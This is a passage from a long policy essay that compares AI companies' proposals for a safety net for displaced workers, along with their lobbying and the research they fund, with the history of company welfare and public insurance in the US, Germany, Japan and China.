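Political donations from the industry have followed a similar pattern. In 2025 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz backed Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes many state AI rules. OpenAI has treated Brockman's donations as personal. In early 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports AI safeguards.

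OpenAI says it opposes state laws because fifty sets of rules would slow American companies down and help China. That is a reasonable argument for a federal standard, but a weaker one for overriding the states before Congress has written that standard. In its letter against SB 1047, OpenAI also warned that engineers and entrepreneurs might leave California, the same fear that kept states from passing pension laws in the 1920s.

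None of this directly contradicts a plan for wealth funds and better unemployment insurance, since a company can sincerely want both lighter safety rules and a larger safety net. OpenAI comes closest to contradicting itself on taxes. In October 2025 it asked the government to extend a 35 percent tax credit for chip factories to AI data centers, which would be worth up to $3.5 billion on a $10 billion data center. Six months later it suggested higher taxes on capital but gave no rate. OpenAI argued that the credit would draw in private investment and speed up construction in the United States, and a company can consistently favor subsidizing construction now and taxing profits later.

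Critics such as Eryk Salvaggio, who calls OpenAI's plan a "policymercial", think such proposals earn goodwill that helps companies fend off regulation. This suspicion is hard to test from public records because lobbyists' quarterly reports must list the issues and bills they worked on and the total they spent, but not which side they took. A company that wanted people to believe in its tax ideas could publish the draft language it gives to Congress and spend its political money on candidates who support those ideas.

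When David Sacks was Trump's adviser on AI, he accused Anthropic of using fear to win rules that would hurt smaller rivals. Swenson thinks some employers gained roughly that kind of advantage from Social Security. Amodei answered that Anthropic had supported exempting smaller companies from SB 53. That is a good reply on safety law, but Anthropic's economic proposals raise the question again. The company would support limits on displacement only if every company had to follow them, and large developers could probably comply with such limits more easily than new ones.

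Other critics object to any partnership between AI companies and the state, even a sincere one. Sacks and Neil Chilson, who warned against government stakes in AI companies, share some of Hoover's worry about the Swope Plan. The labor leaders of 1933 objected instead that executives would be in charge. A 5 percent government stake is much less than Swope wanted, because it would give the companies no power to fix prices or supervise their industry. It would come closer to his plan if the government also let the same few companies write the safety rules.

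### Research that AI companies pay for

Rockefeller's money paid for Latimer's pension survey, and both defenders and critics of company pensions have since used its figures. So a funder with a stake in the results can pay for good evidence. The best recent example is the basic income trial that Altman and OpenAI helped to fund.

OpenResearch, a nonprofit that Altman founded, ran the trial in Texas and Illinois from late 2020. It recruited 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 with low incomes and chose 1,000 of them at random to receive $1,000 a month for three years. The other 2,000 received $50 a month, which gave them a reason to keep answering surveys. Because the groups were assigned at random, later differences between them should come from the larger payments.

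Eva Vivalt of the University of Toronto and her colleagues reported in July 2024 that people who received $1,000 a month worked about 1.3 fewer hours a week than the comparison group and were 2 percentage points less likely to be in the labor force. Excluding the payments, their income was about $1,500 a year lower, or roughly 13 cents for each extra dollar they received. Their jobs did not get better. They had more leisure, and a separate paper found that their stress and food security improved at first but the gains faded.

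The researchers published these results even though a promoter of basic income would have wanted different ones. They had also filed their analysis plan in advance, which made it harder to select flattering results. Supporters and opponents of cash payments can both use the findings, since the extra security might justify working an hour or so less a week.

The trial provides little evidence about displacement, however. Most participants could look for work in a strong job market, and they knew that the payments would end. A claims clerk whose occupation had vanished might respond differently. The trial also could not measure the effect of the taxes that a national program would need.

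Funders often influence research by choosing which questions to study. Anthropic's $200 million fund can pay for honest trials of wage insurance and never pay for a study of compulsory share transfers. Its offer to study who would really bear a tax on AI is encouraging, because the answer could be awkward for the company. Access to data is also a problem, because only Anthropic and OpenAI have full records of how people use their models at work. An outside economist may need a company's permission to check its findings.

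Wired reported in December 2025 that economist Tom Cunningham had left OpenAI and told colleagues that its economic research team was under pressure to advocate for the company. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that the company should work on solutions as well as publish research on problems. That is a fair aim for a company, but it is a reason to want outside research too. Grants are safer when outside reviewers choose the projects and researchers can publish whatever they find. OpenAI's credits of up to $1 million need extra care, because a researcher who depends on them may need to stay on good terms with the company.

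### Judging a proposal by its author

A defender of the companies could rightly say that the motive behind a proposal doesn't change whether its content is good. Swope wanted workers to keep their benefits when they changed jobs, and his wish to run American industry did not make that a mistake. The main flaw in the Clark Amendment was that healthy companies could leave the weak ones behind in the public fund. A senator could have found that flaw without knowing that a pension salesman had thought of the exemption.

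Who wrote a proposal matters more when the proposal is unfinished. OpenAI has not said who would put the starting money into its wealth fund, and Anthropic has not said which companies would pay for a basic income. Somebody will have to settle those details, and the companies will send lobbyists who understand the subject better than most legislators. The three lawyers in 1935 looked for loopholes in a draft that came from the insurance business, but two weeks was too short to close them. Congress would need people like them to write the missing details, with no stake in AI and much more time.

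## When public programs replaced company welfare, and when they did not

Company welfare continued after the Social Security Act passed. Over the following decades, the government took over some company schemes, others shrank as public insurance grew, and many expanded. An insurer that pays a pension to its retired clerks can illustrate how these outcomes differ.

- Takeover: the insurer runs short of money, and the government pays the clerks what the company promised them.
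- Replacement: the government creates a compulsory pension that does the job of the insurer's plan, for the clerks and for everyone else.
- Layering: the government pays a basic pension, and the insurer adds its own on top.
- Crowding out: the clerks are content with the insurer's pension and do not press for a public one, so Congress never creates it.

Health economists often use "crowding out" for the reverse case, in which people drop private insurance because a public program has become available.

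### The government takes over the railroad pensions

By 1927 more than 80 percent of American railroad employees worked for a company with a formal pension plan, but few ever received a benefit. According to the Railroad Retirement Board, the federal agency that now pays railroad pensions, employers could end the plans at will, and workers could not freely transfer their credits to another railroad. Most plans had too little money to survive even a temporary setback.

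In the early 1930s, traffic collapsed and railroads cut pensions. Seniority rules protected the longest-serving men from layoffs, so the workforce had a disproportionate number of older workers (Railroad Retirement Board, 2017), who could not afford to retire.

In 1934 Congress created the first federal pension system for workers outside government. Workers would pay 2 percent of their wages and the railroads twice as much. The Pullman Company, two express companies and 134 large railroads sued. The government's lawyers argued that Congress could require pensions under its power to regulate trade between the states, because workers with a secure old age do better work. The Supreme Court rejected this in 1935 by five votes to four. In the opinions abridged in HistoryCentral's *Railroad Retirement Board vs. Alton Railroad Co*, Justice Owen Roberts replied that on the same reasoning Congress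 could make employers supply food, clothing and housing. He also doubted that a compulsory pension would earn the loyalty that a voluntary one did. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes, dissenting, thought that workers would value the protection whatever the motive behind it. He wrote that voluntary plans "may have the defect of being voluntary", since companies could withdraw them.

Edwin Krauthoff, a lawyer for the railroad unions, then drafted two separate bills, one to tax and one to pay annuities, hoping that each could survive alone. He defended them in August 1935, eight days after Roosevelt signed the Social Security Act, at a hearing published as the Senate Committee on Finance's *Taxation of Interstate Carriers and Employees* (1935). To keep the annuity legally separate from the tax, he told senators that the annuity was "a gratuity" and that Congress could repeal it at any time.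 Judges had used the same idea to reject workers' claims to company pensions. Krauthoff also said that a combined tax of 6 percent would cover the cost for at least ten years, after which the rate would have to rise to 10 percent and perhaps 15.

A federal court blocked the new taxes in June 1936 but allowed the payments, so the Board began awarding annuities in July without the revenue meant to fund them. That December, Roosevelt's *Letter on Retirement Pensions for Railroad Employees* (1936) urged the railroads and unions to negotiate. They reached an agreement in May 1937 (Robinson, *Railroad Retirement Act*), and Congress passed it a month later with little opposition. Workers and railroads would each pay 2.75 percent of the first $300 of monthly pay. Compared with the 1934 law, the railroads' rate fell by nearly a third and the workers' rate rose by more than a third.

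In July 1937 the Railroad Retirement Board took over almost 50,000 pensioners and restored the pension amounts the railroads had cut. Many of them had waited about five years for their full pensions. By the end of 1938, the Board reports, almost 100,000 employees had retired under the new system, and the number of railroad workers aged 65 and over had fallen by more than half in two years.

This takeover had unusual advantages. The unions represented about a million workers and had volunteered to pay the tax. The railroads wanted older men to retire so they could promote younger ones. Congress had regulated the industry since 1887, so a federal agency for railroad workers was not a strange idea.

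The railroad industry later shrank, as coal mining did, and fewer workers paid in. But Congress had linked the railroad retirement system to Social Security in 1951, so that the two would share costs as if Social Security covered railroad workers directly. *An Overview of the Railroad Retirement Program* (2008) reports that the yearly transfers have favored the railroad system since 1959 and reached $3.8 billion in 2006. Workers in every other industry now help support the retirees of a declining one. A fund for displaced claims clerks that relied on AI companies alone would not have that support.

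### Krupp's schemes and Bismarck's insurance

Krupp, the steelmaker in the German city of Essen, ran some of the best-known company welfare in nineteenth-century Europe. It started a sickness fund in 1836, made membership compulsory in 1853 and added pensions in 1855. Company housing and stores followed in the 1860s. Workers who left or were dismissed lost their pensions and their contributions. In 1877 Alfred Krupp warned his workers to stay out of politics, and the company dismissed socialists.

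Otto von Bismarck, the German chancellor, had a similar aim for the whole country. He banned socialist organizations in 1878 and hoped that insurance would attach workers to the state. Parliament passed three laws:

- Sickness insurance (1883) paid at least half of a worker's usual wage for up to 13 weeks. Workers paid two-thirds of the contributions and employers one-third.
- Accident insurance (1884) drew only on employers' contributions.
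- Old-age and disability insurance (1889) split the contributions equally, with the state adding 50 marks a year to each pension. Old-age pensions began at 70.

Prussian miners' funds were a closer precedent for these laws than Krupp, which popular histories sometimes present as the model. Krupp did show that a large employer could make insurance compulsory and deduct contributions from wages. The miners' funds, which an 1854 law made compulsory, took contributions from both workers and employers and covered a whole trade. In the late 1870s Carl Ferdinand von Stumm, an ironmaster and member of parliament, proposed extending that arrangement to factory workers. Louis Baare, who ran a rival steel company in Bochum, wrote an early draft for accident insurance. He and other employers disliked an 1871 law that let injured workers sue them, so compulsory insurance appealed to them as a way to reduce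 lawsuits as well as worker unrest.

Bismarck's laws removed much of employers' discretion but left them much of the administration. A company could keep its sickness fund if the fund paid at least the legal minimum. Krupp kept its fund on those terms, along with its own pension as a supplement. Senator Clark wanted something similar for American pensions in 1935, but German companies had less opportunity to leave out high-risk workers, because everyone in a covered job had to belong to some fund. Company-based funds still insure around ten million Germans, though most now accept members from outside the company.

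Krupp's workers therefore went through the change without losing sickness cover. Workers elsewhere waited longer. The emperor announced the program in 1881, and the first old-age pensions began in 1891. Fear of socialism and employers' dislike of lawsuits were enough to bring about the program without a company scheme collapsing first. The insurance did not win workers' votes, and in 1890 the socialists received more votes than any other party.

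### Health insurance at work in the United States

The usual account of American health insurance begins in 1942, when the government limited wage increases but let employers add modest insurance and pension benefits. A 1943 tax ruling made employers' group health insurance premiums tax-free for workers, and Congress wrote the exemption into the tax code in 1954. A worker who owes 22 percent in income tax and 7.65 percent in payroll tax keeps about $7,000 of an extra $10,000 in wages, but pays no tax if the employer spends the $10,000 on health insurance instead.

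In *The Politics of Economic Security* (2004), the historian Jennifer Klein says she thinks this account gets the cause wrong. She points out that the National War Labor Board, which settled wartime disputes, repeatedly refused to order employers to start insurance plans and only made them keep the plans they had. But this evidence doesn't refute the whole account. Employers who needed workers and could not raise wages still had a reason to offer insurance without an order, and commercial hospital insurance grew from 1 million people before the war to 8.5 million by 1944.

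Klein's explanation starts with the New Deal, which made people expect security from government. In the late 1930s unions, doctors and neighborhood groups set up health plans that belonged to their members or the community, and many also campaigned for national insurance. These plans typically charged everyone the same rate, so healthy members helped pay for sick ones. In 1946 the United Auto Workers told its locals to demand 3 percent of payroll from employers for a union program. Employers refused, and in 1947 Congress barred unions from running such funds alone.

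Employers bought commercial insurance instead, often before their unions had agreed to it. Business Week warned executives that if management mishandled the demand for security, the worker might "transfer his demands from the bargaining table to the ballot box." Under the 1950 contract at General Motors, the company paid half of the premiums and gave the union no part in choosing or running the plan. Most insurers set each company's rate by its own workers' medical costs. Unions opposed this at first because it ended the sharing of costs between healthy and sick people, but by the late 1950s many had accepted it as a benefit for their members. Klein argues that company insurance weakened the labor movement's push for public insurance and tied health care to steady employment at one firm.

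In his 2002 book *The Divided Welfare State*, the political scientist Jacob Hacker compared pensions with health insurance and concluded that it mattered whether public or company plans came first. Congress created Social Security before most workers had company pensions, so employers built their plans around it. In health care, employer plans spread first. Insured workers then had something to lose from reform, and employers, insurers and hospitals had a stake in the existing system. Congress could fill gaps, as it did in 1965 with Medicare for people 65 and older and Medicaid for many poor people, but it could not easily replace employer coverage. In 1993 and 1994, opponents of President Clinton's health plan aimed their advertising at people who already had insurance. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 left employer plans in place.

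Comparing pensions with health insurance holds the country and most employers constant, but not the opposition. Doctors fought public health insurance hard and had no similar interest in pensions. They had helped defeat proposals in several states by 1920, and Roosevelt left health insurance out of the 1935 act. Few Americans had health cover of any kind then, so employer insurance cannot have caused those defeats. In Canada, about half the population had private medical insurance in the early 1960s, yet Parliament voted in 1966 to fund a public system. In the United States, Medicare passed with strong support from unions whose working members already had company insurance.

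Company benefits can increase support for a public program. Steel and auto contracts signed in 1949 and 1950 promised many workers a pension of $100 a month including Social Security. Each dollar Congress added to Social Security saved the company a dollar, so some large employers stopped resisting an increase. In 1950 Congress raised benefits by an average of 77 percent. An AI company that promised displaced workers a fixed income and counted public benefits toward it would also save money when those benefits rose, but one that paid a flat sum on top of public benefits would not.

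So crowding out was probably one of the obstacles that delayed national health insurance. Crowding out is most likely where a private benefit reaches the people with the most political influence and leaves out everyone else. In the 1960s, 79 percent of Americans had hospital insurance, though many had little or no coverage for doctors' bills. In 2024, according to the Census Bureau, employer plans covered about 54 percent of the population, and 27 million people, or 8 percent, had no insurance.

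### When the employer was the safety net

After the Second World War, large Japanese companies offered their regular staff secure jobs, housing and pensions in addition to public programs. Japan has required everyone to belong to a health insurance plan since 1961. A worker who leaves or loses a job at a large company can stay insured by joining a municipal plan.

Japan also tried something close to the Clark Amendment. From 1966 a large company could run part of its workers' public pension itself, in return for lower contributions to the government. This worked while investments did well, and by the mid-1990s nearly 1,900 such funds covered about 12 million people. After share prices and interest rates fell, the funds could not earn the returns they had assumed, and companies had to make up the difference. A law that took effect in 2002 let companies return the public part to the government,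 and many of the largest did. In 2012 the investment firm AIJ was found to have lost about ¥100 billion, mainly from smaller companies' funds. A 2013 law closed the system to new funds and pushed most of the remaining ones to dissolve. Because the companies had taken on a public obligation under public rules, the government could take it back, and workers kept the public part of their pension.

Workers outside the arrangement fared worse. In the recession of late 2008, manufacturers dismissed temporary workers, many of whom lived in company dormitories and so lost their housing too. About 500 people spent the new year at a tent camp that unions and charities had set up in a Tokyo park opposite the labor ministry. Many had worked too briefly to qualify for unemployment insurance. The government eased the eligibility rules in 2009 and 2010. It also started temporary support for people in training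 in mid-2009 and made it permanent in October 2011, at ¥100,000 a month.

China had much less public welfare in place. State enterprises gave their workers lifetime jobs, housing, medical care, pensions and often schooling, and paid for these from their own budgets. Most urban workers had no separate safety net. In the 1990s many state enterprises were losing money, and the government let them lay off workers. According to a government white paper, state enterprises laid off about 28 million people between 1998 and 2003. Urban state employment fell from about 113 million in 1995 to 65 million in 2005.

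From 1998 each enterprise that laid workers off had to set up a reemployment service center. The center paid workers a living allowance for up to three years, kept up their pension, medical and unemployment insurance contributions, and helped them look for work. The government, the enterprise and the unemployment insurance funds were each supposed to pay a third of the cost. People who found no job could then claim unemployment insurance for up to two years and after that a means-tested minimum income. In principle these programs left no gap in support, but they depended partly on money from enterprises that were already failing. Some paid the allowance late or not at all, and workers at smaller collectively owned firms often got little. In March 2002 tens of thousands of laid-off and retired workers protested in the industrial cities of Daqing and Liaoyang over severance terms, unpaid benefits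 and corruption.

China introduced the public programs during the layoffs. It adopted a unified pension system for urban workers in 1997, medical insurance for them in 1998, and national rules for unemployment insurance and the urban minimum income in 1999. The minimum income reached fewer than 3 million people in 1999 and more than 20 million in 2002, after the central government had taken on much more of the cost. Medical coverage took longest because the new insurance was for people with jobs. A national survey in 2003 found that about 45 percent of city residents had no health insurance. The government did not begin a program for urban residents without work until 2007, so a worker who lost his job in 1997 could have waited ten years for coverage.

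### What came before a lasting public program

| Case | What preceded it | How long people waited |
|---|---|---|
| US railroad pensions | Failing company plans, strong unions and two laws that courts blocked | About five years on reduced pensions |
| German social insurance | Socialist gains and employers' dislike of injury lawsuits | No gap in sickness cover at Krupp, and ten years from announcement to the first old-age pensions |
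| US health insurance | For older people, a long union campaign and a Democratic landslide in 1964 | Thirty-one years from the Social Security Act to the start of Medicare, with no universal program for younger people |
| Support for Japanese temporary workers | Layoffs and a visible protest | Several months for temporary help, nearly three years for a permanent program |
| Chinese urban insurance | Mass layoffs and protests | Up to about ten years for health insurance |

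How long workers waited for public help depended more on what the government already had in place than on how badly the company scheme had failed. Japan could loosen the rules of an existing program within months, whereas China had to build several programs while people were losing their jobs. Organized workers helped bring about public action, but Chinese workers got a response without independent unions once unrest threatened the government. All five cases ended with some public action, so they can't show how often a failed company scheme leads to none.

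### Public plans from outside the AI companies

Economists and research groups with no AI product to sell have also published plans, which differ most on whether to help only the people AI displaces. *Resilient by Design* proposes two tiers. The first would give workers displaced by AI longer unemployment benefits, retraining and wage insurance. The second would shift the emphasis to an income guarantee if joblessness became widespread and lasting. AI Frontiers' *We Need a New Kind of Insurance for AI Job Loss* (2025) also argues for dedicated insurance.

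The opposing view is that support should not depend on why someone lost a job. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* would strengthen support for everyone who loses a job, and The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* prefers general unemployment insurance. A general program would not require workers to prove that AI caused their job loss, but it would cost more.

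General unemployment insurance also has gaps. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* notes that claims did not rise with unemployment in 2026, a sign that many people who lose work never claim benefits. Eligibility depends on past wages, which excludes graduates looking for a first job, and some people give up on the paperwork. The five policy planks that Equitable Growth published in November are therefore meant to help workers now, whatever AI turns out to do. *AI Disruption Plan*, from the center-left research group Third Way, would set a national minimum for unemployment benefits, make extra help start automatically and add federal wage insurance. The national minimum would help workers in states with low payments.

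| Approach | Who would qualify | Who would pay | What a claimant could enforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance for AI job loss | Workers who can show that AI displaced them | AI companies, employers or taxpayers, as Congress decides | A benefit set in law, after proof of the cause |
| Stronger unemployment insurance | Workers who lose a job for any reason and have earned enough | Mostly employers through payroll taxes, with federal money for extensions | A benefit set in law, with an appeal to a state tribunal |
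| Income guarantee | People below a set income, or everyone | Taxpayers | A payment set in law, without proof of the cause |
| A company's own pledge | Whoever the company chooses | The company | Nothing, unless the company signs a contract |

Congress can repeal any of the first three, as Krauthoff told the senators in 1935, but until it does, an official who refuses a valid claim is breaking the law.

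Robert Litan, an economist who has argued for insuring displaced workers' wages since the 1980s, favors what he calls transition insurance. He sets out its costs in *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*, published by Brookings. Whether such insurance is affordable depends mostly on how many people claim. Suppose a program paid half of the $15,000 pay gap in Amodei's paralegal example for two years. With a million new claimants a year, it would cost about $15 billion a year once fully running, or some $94 for each of roughly 160 million American workers. With ten million, it would cost $150 billion, or about $940 each, with fewer people in work to pay for it. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, accordingly treat permanent job displacement as a separate scenario for the federal budget.

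Some critics would not build any of these programs. In *Government Won't Help AI Job Transition*, Solon and Phil Gramm, a former Republican senator from Texas, argue that past programs did little for the workers they were meant to help and could idle millions if expanded. Their warning fits the disappointing results of some retraining programs better than it fits the American wage insurance program, which raised employment.

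Cash benefits may also fail to cover a laid-off worker's most expensive loss, health insurance. Edwards (2026), an economist, would let unemployed people choose a public job in place of benefits, but considers health insurance the main obstacle to any long-term program. Under a federal law called COBRA, laid-off workers can usually keep their employer's plan for a time, but they must also pay the employer's share. In 2025 the average family plan cost about $27,000 a year, according to the health research group KFF, and workers paid about $570 a month toward it. Under COBRA the same plan costs about $2,300 a month, which is more than the average unemployment benefit of roughly $2,000 a month.
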